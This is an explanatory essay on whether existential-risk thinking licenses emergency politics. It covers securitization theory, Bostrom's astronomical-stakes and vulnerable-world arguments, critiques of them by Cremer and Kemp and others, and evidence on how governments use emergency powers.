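# Existential Risk and Emergency Politics: Does the Field License Extraordinary Measures or Resist Them?

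## What is securitization, and how does existential risk come into it?

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat, so that measures outside the ordinary rules seem justified. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver introduced the idea in a 1989 working paper. He, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School because they worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen.

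Existential risk is a newer term from philosophy. It means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who use the term worry mostly about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence, along with a few natural dangers such as asteroid impacts. Many of these people press governments to act.

Securitization theory and the study of existential risk share the word "existential". Anyone who warns that a technology could end humanity is describing an existential threat, and on the Copenhagen account, emergency politics begins with such descriptions. Emergency politics is government by extraordinary measures, justified by urgency and necessity.

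### How an issue becomes a security issue

For most of the Cold War, scholars considered a state secure if it could repel a military attack. During the 1980s, many of them wanted to extend the term "security" to poverty, pollution or migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected to both camps' assumptions that security is a condition that exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is better.

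Wæver proposed treating the use of the word "security" as an action. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people sometimes act by speaking, as a bride does when she says "I do" to get married rather than to describe a marriage. Wæver argued that an official who calls a development a security matter similarly moves it into a special category and claims a right to use "whatever means are necessary to block it".

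A thought experiment from the recent debate over AI and national security illustrates his point. Country A builds a coal-fired power plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills ten of B's citizens every year. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A then fires a missile across the border and kills five people, B's government might openly discuss attacking the launch site, although the plant kills twice as many people every year. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, makes the same point with a real example. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments cited terrorism when they suspended civil rights and set up large surveillance programs.

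A skeptic can reply that B is right to treat the missile differently, since a government that fires one may fire a hundred, whereas smoke is not a sign of further attacks. Wæver would partly agree. He described security as a field of contests between wills, in which one side tries to override another's sovereignty, and he noted that environmental harm is generally unintentional. The example therefore doesn't prove that speech is what makes something a threat, but it does show that death tolls don't predict which dangers are treated as security threats.

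Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde broke the process into parts, starting with a securitizing actor, the person or group who declares that something faces an existential threat. This is usually somebody in authority, such as a minister, but it can also be someone outside government. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter, *Securitization Theory*, quotes the 1998 book's list of possible actors, which includes lobbyists and pressure groups. A research institute or a campaign against AI can therefore be a securitizing actor, though it has less power to back its claims.

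The actor names a referent object, the thing it says is under threat and needs protection. The classic referent object is the state, but it can also be a nation, an industry, a species or the climate. What counts as "existential" depends on that object, so in this theory an existential threat may kill nobody. In Wæver's terms, a state that loses its sovereignty has not survived, and a society that loses its identity fears that it will not survive. The appeal to survival gives the claim its priority because, Wæver reasoned, if the state does not survive, every other question on its agenda becomes irrelevant.

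The actor uses the threat to argue for an extraordinary measure, an action that breaks or suspends rules that are ordinarily binding, or that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable. The actor claims the measure is necessary because normal procedures are too slow or too weak, and the referent object will perish without it.

An issue is securitized only when the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measure. Until then, there is only a securitizing move, an attempt to present something as an existential threat. Suppose B's environment minister makes such a move by announcing that A's power plant endangers the nation's survival and calling for an air strike. If the cabinet sends a diplomatic protest instead, the move has failed and the smoke remains an ordinary political dispute. If the cabinet and parliament agree and send the planes, B has securitized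 the plant. This distinction matters when judging people who warn of extinction, because a warning, however alarming, is at most a securitizing move.

The audience is also the weakest part of the theory. In their literature review, *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) complain that the original theory never made clear who the audience is or how an observer can tell that it has agreed. They discuss Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament without winning over the public. Whether Britain securitized Iraq depends on whether Parliament or the public counts as the audience. Balzacq and colleagues advise scholars to look for the "enabling audience", whose assent empowers somebody to act. For measures against a dangerous technology, that would normally be a cabinet, a legislature or a president.

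Critics have accused the Copenhagen School of taking liberal democracy as the norm from which emergencies depart. Wæver and Buzan (2020), in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, answer that "normal politics" means whatever rules held before someone claimed an exception, in a dictatorship as much as in a democracy. They cite the 1998 book, which concedes that in some places secrecy and rights violations are the rule, and that rulers there need no security argument to practice them.

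### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary debate and law. Wæver, whose slogan for this approach was "less security, more politics!", came to favor it by watching Eastern Europe. Communist governments there tied public order to the survival of the system, so they could treat a demand for more contact with the West as an attack on the state and use any means to suppress it. Westerners who wanted change had to pursue it without provoking that response. Détente, the easing of East-West tension from the 1960s on, and West Germany's policy toward the East in particular, worked by reassurance. Western governments removed some of the threats that the Eastern regimes felt, and with them some of the regimes' excuses for emergency measures. Wæver thought détente had helped prepare the way for the revolutions of 1989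 but had not caused them. He argued that the security claim stopped working that year, when nobody in the ruling elites wanted to make the call to order.

This particular history may limit how well the preference applies to a different sort of danger, such as a lethal pandemic. The "threats" then were largely citizens who wanted more freedom, and few people now think that their governments' survival justified what was done to protect it.

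More generally, Wæver argues that securitization brings a logic of necessity, narrows the choices and gives more power to a smaller elite. Since elites decide what counts as security, they can use the label to take control of an issue. Hansen (2012) adds in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that securitization implies a right to keep information from the public, so people may be unable to demand a return to normal rules even if they would have done so had they known.

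Environmental damage is the closest to existential risk of the cases Wæver examined in 1995. He granted that the security label dramatizes the problem effectively. But he and several other scholars feared that it would also favor centralized state responses poorly suited to the problem, and encourage people to look for culprits abroad and overlook their own country's part in the damage. He was inclined to treat the environment as an economic matter, where producers and consumers would have to account for the costs.

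Wæver and Buzan call desecuritization preferable in the abstract but allow that a concrete situation may call for securitization. Hansen quotes Wæver's remark that some scenarios are worrying enough that responsibility requires securitization, "in order to block the worst". Human extinction would seem to qualify if anything does, so the theory's founders allow for securitizing it. They offer no general rule for when to securitize, and Wæver doubted that one could exist. Rita Floyd disagreed, and her theory of just securitization sets out moral conditions for emergency measures.

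An issue that leaves emergency mode also does not always return to open debate. Claudia Aradau pointed out that it can pass to risk experts who manage it with little public argument, and Wæver and Buzan have accepted the correction. This is a realistic possibility for existential risk because so many experts work in the field.

### Existential risk and the people who study it

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord defined it more simply in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover more than extinction. Ord includes a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. A world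 tyranny that could not be overthrown would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if its founders had set out to prevent some other danger.

The existential-risk field consists of the researchers, institutes and advocacy groups that study existential risks or campaign to reduce them. Its early center was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Other organizations include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The field also includes campaigns such as PauseAI, whose members want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Much of the money has come from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The field has no formal membership or common program, and the people in it disagree sharply about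 how much power governments should have.

Bostrom and Ord use "existential" differently from the Copenhagen School. For them it describes an outcome, whose likelihood does not depend on what anyone says about it. A comet on a collision course that no astronomer has seen is an existential risk. In the Copenhagen theory, an issue becomes an existential threat when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and an audience agrees. Some European governments have presented migrants as a threat to national cohesion and culture, but migration poses no existential risk in Bostrom's sense. One can therefore accept the Copenhagen theory and still think the danger of extinction is real and large, since the theory describes how societies treat a danger and does not estimate its size.

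Humanity is also an awkward referent object. In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state, and that no tradition of thought stood behind any other sense of the word. In *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver turned to larger scales and explained why their theory had focused on states and similar groups. Such groups easily cast one another as threats, whereas a speaker who claims that something endangers the whole international system has trouble finding an audience. A minister can tell a parliament that the country is in danger, but someone who says the same of the species has to address some two hundred governments, most of them concerned about rivals. The political scientist Nathan Sears nevertheless built a framework of existential security with humankind as its referent object.

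Talk about distant dangers need not follow the logic of securitization. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished threats from risks. In this scheme, securitization deals with direct causes of harm, such as an enemy to fend off, while riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term, precautionary governance. Corry was answering scholars who saw the language of risk as a wider form of securitization, in which exceptional measures become permanent and extend to hypothetical dangers. Corry thought risk politics was distinct from securitization and had dangers of its own.

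Much work on existential risk looks like riskification. An analyst who estimates the chance of an engineered pandemic this century and recommends better screening of DNA orders is trying to change background conditions. A campaigner who says that the next generation of AI systems may kill everyone, and that governments must stop it now, is much closer to making a securitizing move. The same person may do both, so a verdict on the field has to rest on particular proposals.

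### When is a measure extraordinary?

To sort those proposals, the rest of this report treats a measure as extraordinary to the extent that it bypasses ordinary legislation or courts, suspends rights, uses force, or depends on secrecy. None of the authors above proposes this working test in this form.

The phrase "to the extent" reflects that measures can be more or less extraordinary. B's strike on the launch site uses force, and its planners would keep it secret until the planes had left. A lawsuit against the owners of the power plant has none of the four features. Parliament voted for the invasion of Iraq, so Blair did not bypass the legislature, but it was still a war. A parliament can also follow every procedure while passing an act that lets the police detain people without trial. In 2005 the US Congress instructed NASA, in an ordinary statute, to search for asteroids that might strike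 the Earth. That measure concerns a textbook existential risk and is not extraordinary in any respect.

The four features concern what a measure does, whether or not anybody calls it an emergency. Hansen notes that some securitizations become so settled in institutions that nobody has to argue for them anymore. A secret surveillance program in its twentieth year still counts, even if nobody gives alarming speeches about it.

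One drawback of the test is that it judges all states by the standards of those with working legislatures and courts. Wæver and Buzan wanted to avoid a fixed standard. By their relative one, a secret arrest in a police state is business as usual, whereas this test treats it as extraordinary wherever it happens. The test will also miss some of what Balzacq counts as securitization, because he does not require a break with normal politics. For him, securitization produces a policy tailored to the threat, and that policy may be quite ordinary in form. This omission matters most to readers interested in how fear shapes routine policy.

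Urgent language alone does not meet the test. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) found that apocalyptic images were common in global debates about cutting emissions, adapting to warming and the security effects of climate change, but that exceptional measures rarely followed. Governments and international bodies mostly turned to risk management instead. A calm memorandum recommending the secret sabotage of a foreign laboratory would meet the test on at least three counts, whereas a speech about the end of the world that closes with a request for research money would not meet it.

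## Why do critics say the field invites emergency politics?

Critics of the existential-risk field usually start from a calculation. Humanity could last for a very long time, so future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. If each future life counts as much as a present one, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else a government could achieve. The critics fear that officials who accept this will also think it justifies overriding court rulings, citizens' rights or a neighboring country's borders.

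### The astronomical-stakes argument

Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He used expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. His cautious estimate assumed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. His bolder estimate assumed that humanity spreads through space and runs minds as computer software, which gave 10⁵² lives. He allowed only a 1 percent chance that this figure was right.

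| | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵² |
| Chance that the estimate is right | taken as given | 1 percent |
| Cut in existential risk | a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) | a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) |
| Product of the rows above | 10⁸ lives | 10³⁰ lives |
| Value that Bostrom states | 100 times a million lives (10⁸) | 100 billion times a billion lives (10²⁰) |

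The cautious sum comes out as Bostrom says, but his figure for the bolder one is ten billion times too low. A puzzled reader noticed the gap in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, and another reader confirmed it. (Some critics quote 10⁵⁴ people. That is Bostrom's figure for years of life, which make 10⁵² lives of a century each.)

The slip understates the result, so correcting it strengthens Bostrom's argument. But the exact numbers matter little to the conclusion, because Bostrom could divide his stated figure by another ten billion and still have ten billion lives, more than the world's present population.

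The assumption about later centuries matters far more. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a few mathematical corrections make the case for reducing existential risk much weaker, though *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the same forum, disputes this. Bostrom's calculation treats the whole future as secure once humanity gets through the present danger, but people who survive this century must also survive the next. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, the figure Ord gives for all existential risk in this one. Humanity would then last about six centuries on average if it got through this one. With a billion people alive at a time, six billion lives would be at stake instead of 10¹⁶, and Bostrom's reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 60 lives instead of a hundred million.

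A defender can reasonably reply that the risk may not stay so high. If there is even a 1 percent chance that humanity soon makes itself safe for good, the same cut is worth about a million lives. But nearly all of that value comes from lasting safety, so a measure that lowers the risk for only twenty years has little value. A lasting measure might be a vaccine or a treaty, but the calculation still gives a reason to prefer permanent measures, whereas constitutions usually present emergency powers as temporary.

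### Can high stakes override moral rules?

Ranking outcomes by expected value does not settle what anyone may do to bring about the best one. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the best choices are those that are best for the far future. They then argue that one ought to choose a near-best option if the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and there are "no serious side-constraints", meaning moral rules against harming people in certain ways even for a good end. They allow that torture, for instance, may be wrong however much is at stake. Their main concern is how to spend charitable money, which usually doesn't violate anyone's rights. The argument can't justify detaining people without trial, because that would violate a serious side-constraint.

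Their 2019 version went further by relying on the principle that when the stakes are high, moral constraints tend to be insignificant in comparison. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen attacks that principle with a well-known thought experiment. Jones is trapped under fallen equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think they should do so however many viewers they annoy, even though with enough viewers the total enjoyment lost would outweigh his pain. If they are right, an act can be right even when the alternative would produce far more value. But the example sets one serious harm against many trivial ones, and dying in a global catastrophe is not trivial. The example therefore refutes the general principle without settling what to do about extinction.

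Relying on moral rules to prevent extraordinary measures raises a harder problem. Another forum post, *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, appeals to moderate deontology, the view that moral rules bind people until following them would have very bad consequences. On this view, even the most serious rules can be broken if the stakes are high enough. Someone who would break a rule to save a million people would certainly break it to save 10³⁰. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's numbers therefore needs either absolute rules or some other limit on extraordinary measures.

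One proposal is to give tiny probabilities less weight. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it would almost certainly save no one, and the thousand would die. They call concern about such gambles one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They tentatively keep the argument because a whole society can improve its odds by much more than one in a trillion.

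An inescapable tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. If a worldwide police state has even a small chance of becoming permanent, that chance is multiplied by the same enormous number of future lives. Bostrom's arithmetic therefore gives a strong reason to fear harsh measures as well as a strong reason to take them. Which reason is stronger depends on estimates of two small probabilities, and people who are sure of their cause tend to guess in its favor. In discussing how much a planner may fail to foresee, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence.

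### Cremer and Kemp on response risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) complained that scholars of existential risk mostly leave response risk, the harm done by the measures taken against a risk, out of their assessments. Climate scientists routinely include it. Both critics worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They published a revised version of the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

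Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that technologically enhanced, "posthuman" forms of life have value. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximize total well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermism gives priority to the far future. Cremer and Kemp admit that few authors hold all three beliefs, but they find the combination in the field's most influential texts.

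Critics argue that rulers use fear to justify emergency powers, and that the greater the fear, the greater the powers they can justify. Kemp uses the term "stomp reflex" for a government's tendency to reassert its authority and hide more of what it does in a crisis. Officials often defend emergency powers by predicting that the public will panic. Cremer and Kemp cite disaster research which finds that mass panic is largely a myth and that elites are more likely to panic or to exploit the catastrophe. They think the threat of extinction would be an ideal excuse for claiming such powers.

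They also think the techno-utopian approach is especially easy to co-opt, because it makes every other concern look small beside an astronomical future. They draw on two warnings from 2021. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on charity helped inspire effective altruism, warned that viewing the world through existential risk could justify almost anything that improves humanity's chances of surviving to spread beyond Earth. His warning carries particular weight because he is a utilitarian and has no general objection to adding up lives. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made a similar case at greater length.

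Cremer and Kemp do not accuse most people in the field of wanting such measures. They compare the danger to Stalin's use of communism to justify a dictatorship, which Marx never intended. The comparison also shows the weakness in their argument, which is that rulers can misuse a doctrine that does not support what they do. Rulers have misused national survival, public health and public order in the same way, and few people conclude that these should go undefended. Bostrom described giving priority to existential risk as a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

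Cremer and Kemp can answer that most doctrines contain competing values that limit one another, whereas a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's figures has no competing value of comparable size. This difference seems real, but it matters most for sincere believers, because a cynical ruler can justify emergency measures with far fewer than 10⁵² lives at stake. The September 11, 2001 attacks killed about three thousand people and led to the Patriot Act.

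Besides warning of misuse, critics say that scholars in the field have already raised extreme measures themselves, citing Bostrom's scenario of worldwide surveillance and his discussion of pre-emptive strikes. Whether Bostrom recommends these measures depends on what he proposes and under which conditions.

### What emergency powers have done

The chapter's main statistical evidence is a study of natural disasters by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. They examined up to 1,511 country-years with at least one sizable disaster, from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the press. They compared death tolls, allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population, region and form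 of government. More people died where constitutions offered governments more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt returned to the finding in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (2024).

Cremer and Kemp report this as a finding about the emergency provisions that a government uses. Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the powers written into constitutions, and they found no significant difference between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not. They explain the correlation by saying that governments exploit disasters for other purposes, but it could have another cause. A country with a history of military rule, for example, might have both a permissive constitution and poor rescue services. The study does weaken the claim that such powers save lives, since the data showed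 no benefit. It provides much less evidence about a danger like an engineered pathogen, where a few days' delay could be fatal and a government might need powers that an earthquake does not require.

Other work roughly estimates how often governments break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 unlawful declarations among 853, or about 13 percent. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. During the pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026). Permissive emergency clauses also raised the risk, and so did stronger rule of law, perhaps because governments with strict rules have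 more rules they can break. Covid-19 is the closest recent event to the pandemics that the field prepares for, so this finding is a reason to doubt that democratic habits are a sufficient safeguard. Both studies measure unlawful emergencies, so they miss measures that were lawful but harmful.

Cremer and Kemp's best historical case is nuclear weapons, which could destroy much of civilization. The United States gave the president alone the authority to launch them. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead within twenty-five minutes. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls the president's sole authority a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that it violates the constitution. Cremer and Kemp also argue, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, that the government's unprecedented nuclear secrecy did little to stop other countries from getting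 the bomb but weakened democratic control of the military.

This case shows that a government can use a real catastrophic danger to justify lasting, undemocratic powers. Under the working test for extraordinary measures, sole launch authority bypasses the legislature and concerns the use of force, and the classification system depends on secrecy by design. But one early step favored democratic control. In August 1945 Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority, which took the decision away from the generals. American officials justified these powers by the danger to the United States, not to humanity. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, who warned in 1955 that nuclear war might end the human race, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. So the nuclear record is stronger evidence against national-security arguments than against warnings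 of extinction.

The response to the attacks of 2001 is the other main case. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days later. The act let the government hold some migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, and Cremer and Kemp say it broadly underpins American surveillance, including the PRISM program that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. PRISM rests on a separate 2008 law, but the bulk collection of telephone records, which Snowden also exposed, did rest on the Patriot Act. Congress ended that program in 2015, and the section of the act behind it lapsed in 2020. The powers could therefore be reversed, but it took a leak of classified documents to start a serious public debate about them. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

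### A trap between dangerous technology and no technology

Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's definition of existential risk creates a further problem because it covers any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A civilization that lived peacefully for a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe. People who accept the definition seem to have to choose between developing dangerous technologies, which may then require constant surveillance, and stopping, which is a catastrophe by definition. Ord also warns against giving up further progress completely, partly because natural dangers would eventually destroy a humanity that could not defend itself.

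Cremer and Kemp reply that governments can sometimes stop a technology without either disaster. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty banning hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed research. The evidence is modest, since the tool armies gave up was of doubtful value.

The better answer to the supposed trap is that only a permanent halt fits the definition of catastrophe. Ord's best guess for the risk of extinction from natural causes is at most 0.05 percent per century. At that rate, a halt of a thousand years would expose humanity to a natural risk of about half a percent, while he puts the total existential risk for this century alone at one in six. Bostrom made the point more strongly in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which Cremer and Kemp count among the founding texts of the techno-utopian approach.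 He calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. The approach therefore permits very long pauses. It traps only those who think both that a technology can never become safe and that living without it forever would be a catastrophe.

Still, Cremer and Kemp were right that the leading texts said little about stopping. *The Precipice* recommended research into safe AI but not a moratorium. Campaigns such as PauseAI have since made a halt a central demand, and debate has turned to how governments would enforce one.

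### Fear and the laws that outlast it

Some critics worry about fear itself, whether or not they mention utilitarianism. An essay in the winter 2025 issue of the British magazine New Humanist treats alarm about superintelligent AI as a possible moral panic, in which members of an elite identify a villain, whip up hostility and press legislators to act in haste. The essayist also borrows the psychological idea of a sacred value, a commitment that people refuse to weigh against costs. Someone who treats preventing extinction as a sacred value may see public consultation, judicial review and expiry dates for laws as dispensable. "Panics fade, but laws linger", the essayist warns, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry clauses.

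Calling the alarm a panic assumes that the danger is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. The essay's examples also show more alarm than emergency action. The share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 to 17 percent between 2022 and 2023. But the European Parliament and Council debated and approved the AI Act in the ordinary way, and the British and American AI safety institutes could only make recommendations. In California, lobbying by companies including OpenAI helped defeat a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

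The essayist accepts that doing too little is also dangerous, and wants action under laws that are transparent, proportionate and open to challenge. Someone who thinks the danger is real can agree with all of this. Expiry dates are useful whether or not the fear is justified, because legislators can renew the law if they still see the danger.

### Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

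In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined calls to slow the development of AI, citing a threat to humanity's existence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that they did so as public opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms grew. She thinks talk of extinction lets executives avoid addressing the harms their products already cause. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses the companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, asks why companies that believe extinction is near do not shut their systems down.

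One possible answer to Wallens's question is that a company that stops alone leaves the work to its competitors, so a frightened executive might sensibly ask for a rule that binds everyone. But a cynical executive would ask for the same rule, so the request is weak evidence of motive. The warnings can also hurt the companies' share prices, at least in the short run. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during that September's round of alarm. The idea also didn't originate with the companies. Bostrom was writing about extinction from AI in 2002, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and scientists such as Yoshua Bengio have pressed for stricter rules than the industry wanted.

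The companies' self-interest is a good reason to examine the rules they propose, though it does not make their warnings false. OpenAI has warned of extinction and has also lobbied against a law on catastrophic risks, which suggests that firms support regulation selectively. Wæver's concern that elites can use the security label to take control of an issue applies here, but licensing rules that only large firms can afford are an old problem that legislatures can correct by ordinary means. The companies would come much closer to emergency politics if they settled such rules in secret with security agencies.

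## Does the vulnerable world hypothesis call for worldwide surveillance?

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked what governments would need to be able to do if a future invention made it easy for anyone to destroy a city. Part of his answer was the ability to watch everybody on Earth all the time. The disaster in question would kill about a billion people, so the argument does not rely on astronomical numbers of future lives and can also persuade readers who care only about people alive now.

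### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

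His main example, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. If President Roosevelt had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities burn, and governments might then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left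 who can build a bomb.

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, raised a good objection when he interviewed Bostrom on stage in April 2019. He suggested that if nuclear explosions were that easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks on top of one another, are easy to do on purpose but almost never happen by chance.

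### The hypothesis and its threshold

Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
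- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Most people pursue ordinary goals such as money, status and comfort, but a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

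Bostrom deliberately sets the hypothesis's threshold for harm below extinction, because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. He thinks that even people who distrust both would accept them to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe but does not base his main argument on it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

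### Which dangers would surveillance address?

Bostrom sorts possible black balls into four types and numbers them 1, 2a, 2b and 0.

| Type | Example | Why devastation follows | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | Global governance |
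| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight harm | Global governance, usually with ordinary enforcement at home |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people adopt a technology with a hidden danger | More caution before the first use, if later users are careful too |

The "safe first strike" scenario is a variation on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because strategists widely believed that nobody could find all of the other side's missile submarines. They may have been wrong. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that the Americans had at one time known exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If both sides had known that the submarines were easy to find, each government would have feared in a crisis that the other was about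 to strike, and whichever fired first would have survived. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could be similar if the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to somebody more reckless.

In the "worse global warming" scenario, the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. No single driver or power company could cause the disaster, and none has much reason to stop emitting.

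The last type, Type-0, covers accidents. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues' calculations correctly ruled this out. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield about six megatons, and it yielded fifteen. A comparable error about the atmosphere would have killed everyone. The strangelets in the table are a hypothetical form of matter that a physics experiment might create and that would convert the whole planet into more strangelets. By Bostrom's definition, a world government would not prevent a Type-0 disaster merely by making states cooperate, because even fully coordinated governments would believe the technology was safe and go ahead with it.

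Surveillance is thus the main remedy for only one of the four types of vulnerability. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. The case for the surveillance state depends on the threat of easy nukes and of biological weapons that might resemble them.

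### Why Bostrom sets weaker remedies aside

Bostrom reaches surveillance by ruling out alternatives, the first of which is halting invention. He thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. But he favors slowing particular technologies, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. These measures would gain time, but they would not help if a weapon permanently outmatched every defense.

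Another option is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose also that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is unknown and could be anywhere from one to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing 8,000 attackers to 4,000 helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures, and the chance of that is about 8 percent.

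Secrecy fails because other scientists will rediscover the dangerous idea. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for glass and batteries. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on the result. The remaining options are preventive policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can bind almost any state.

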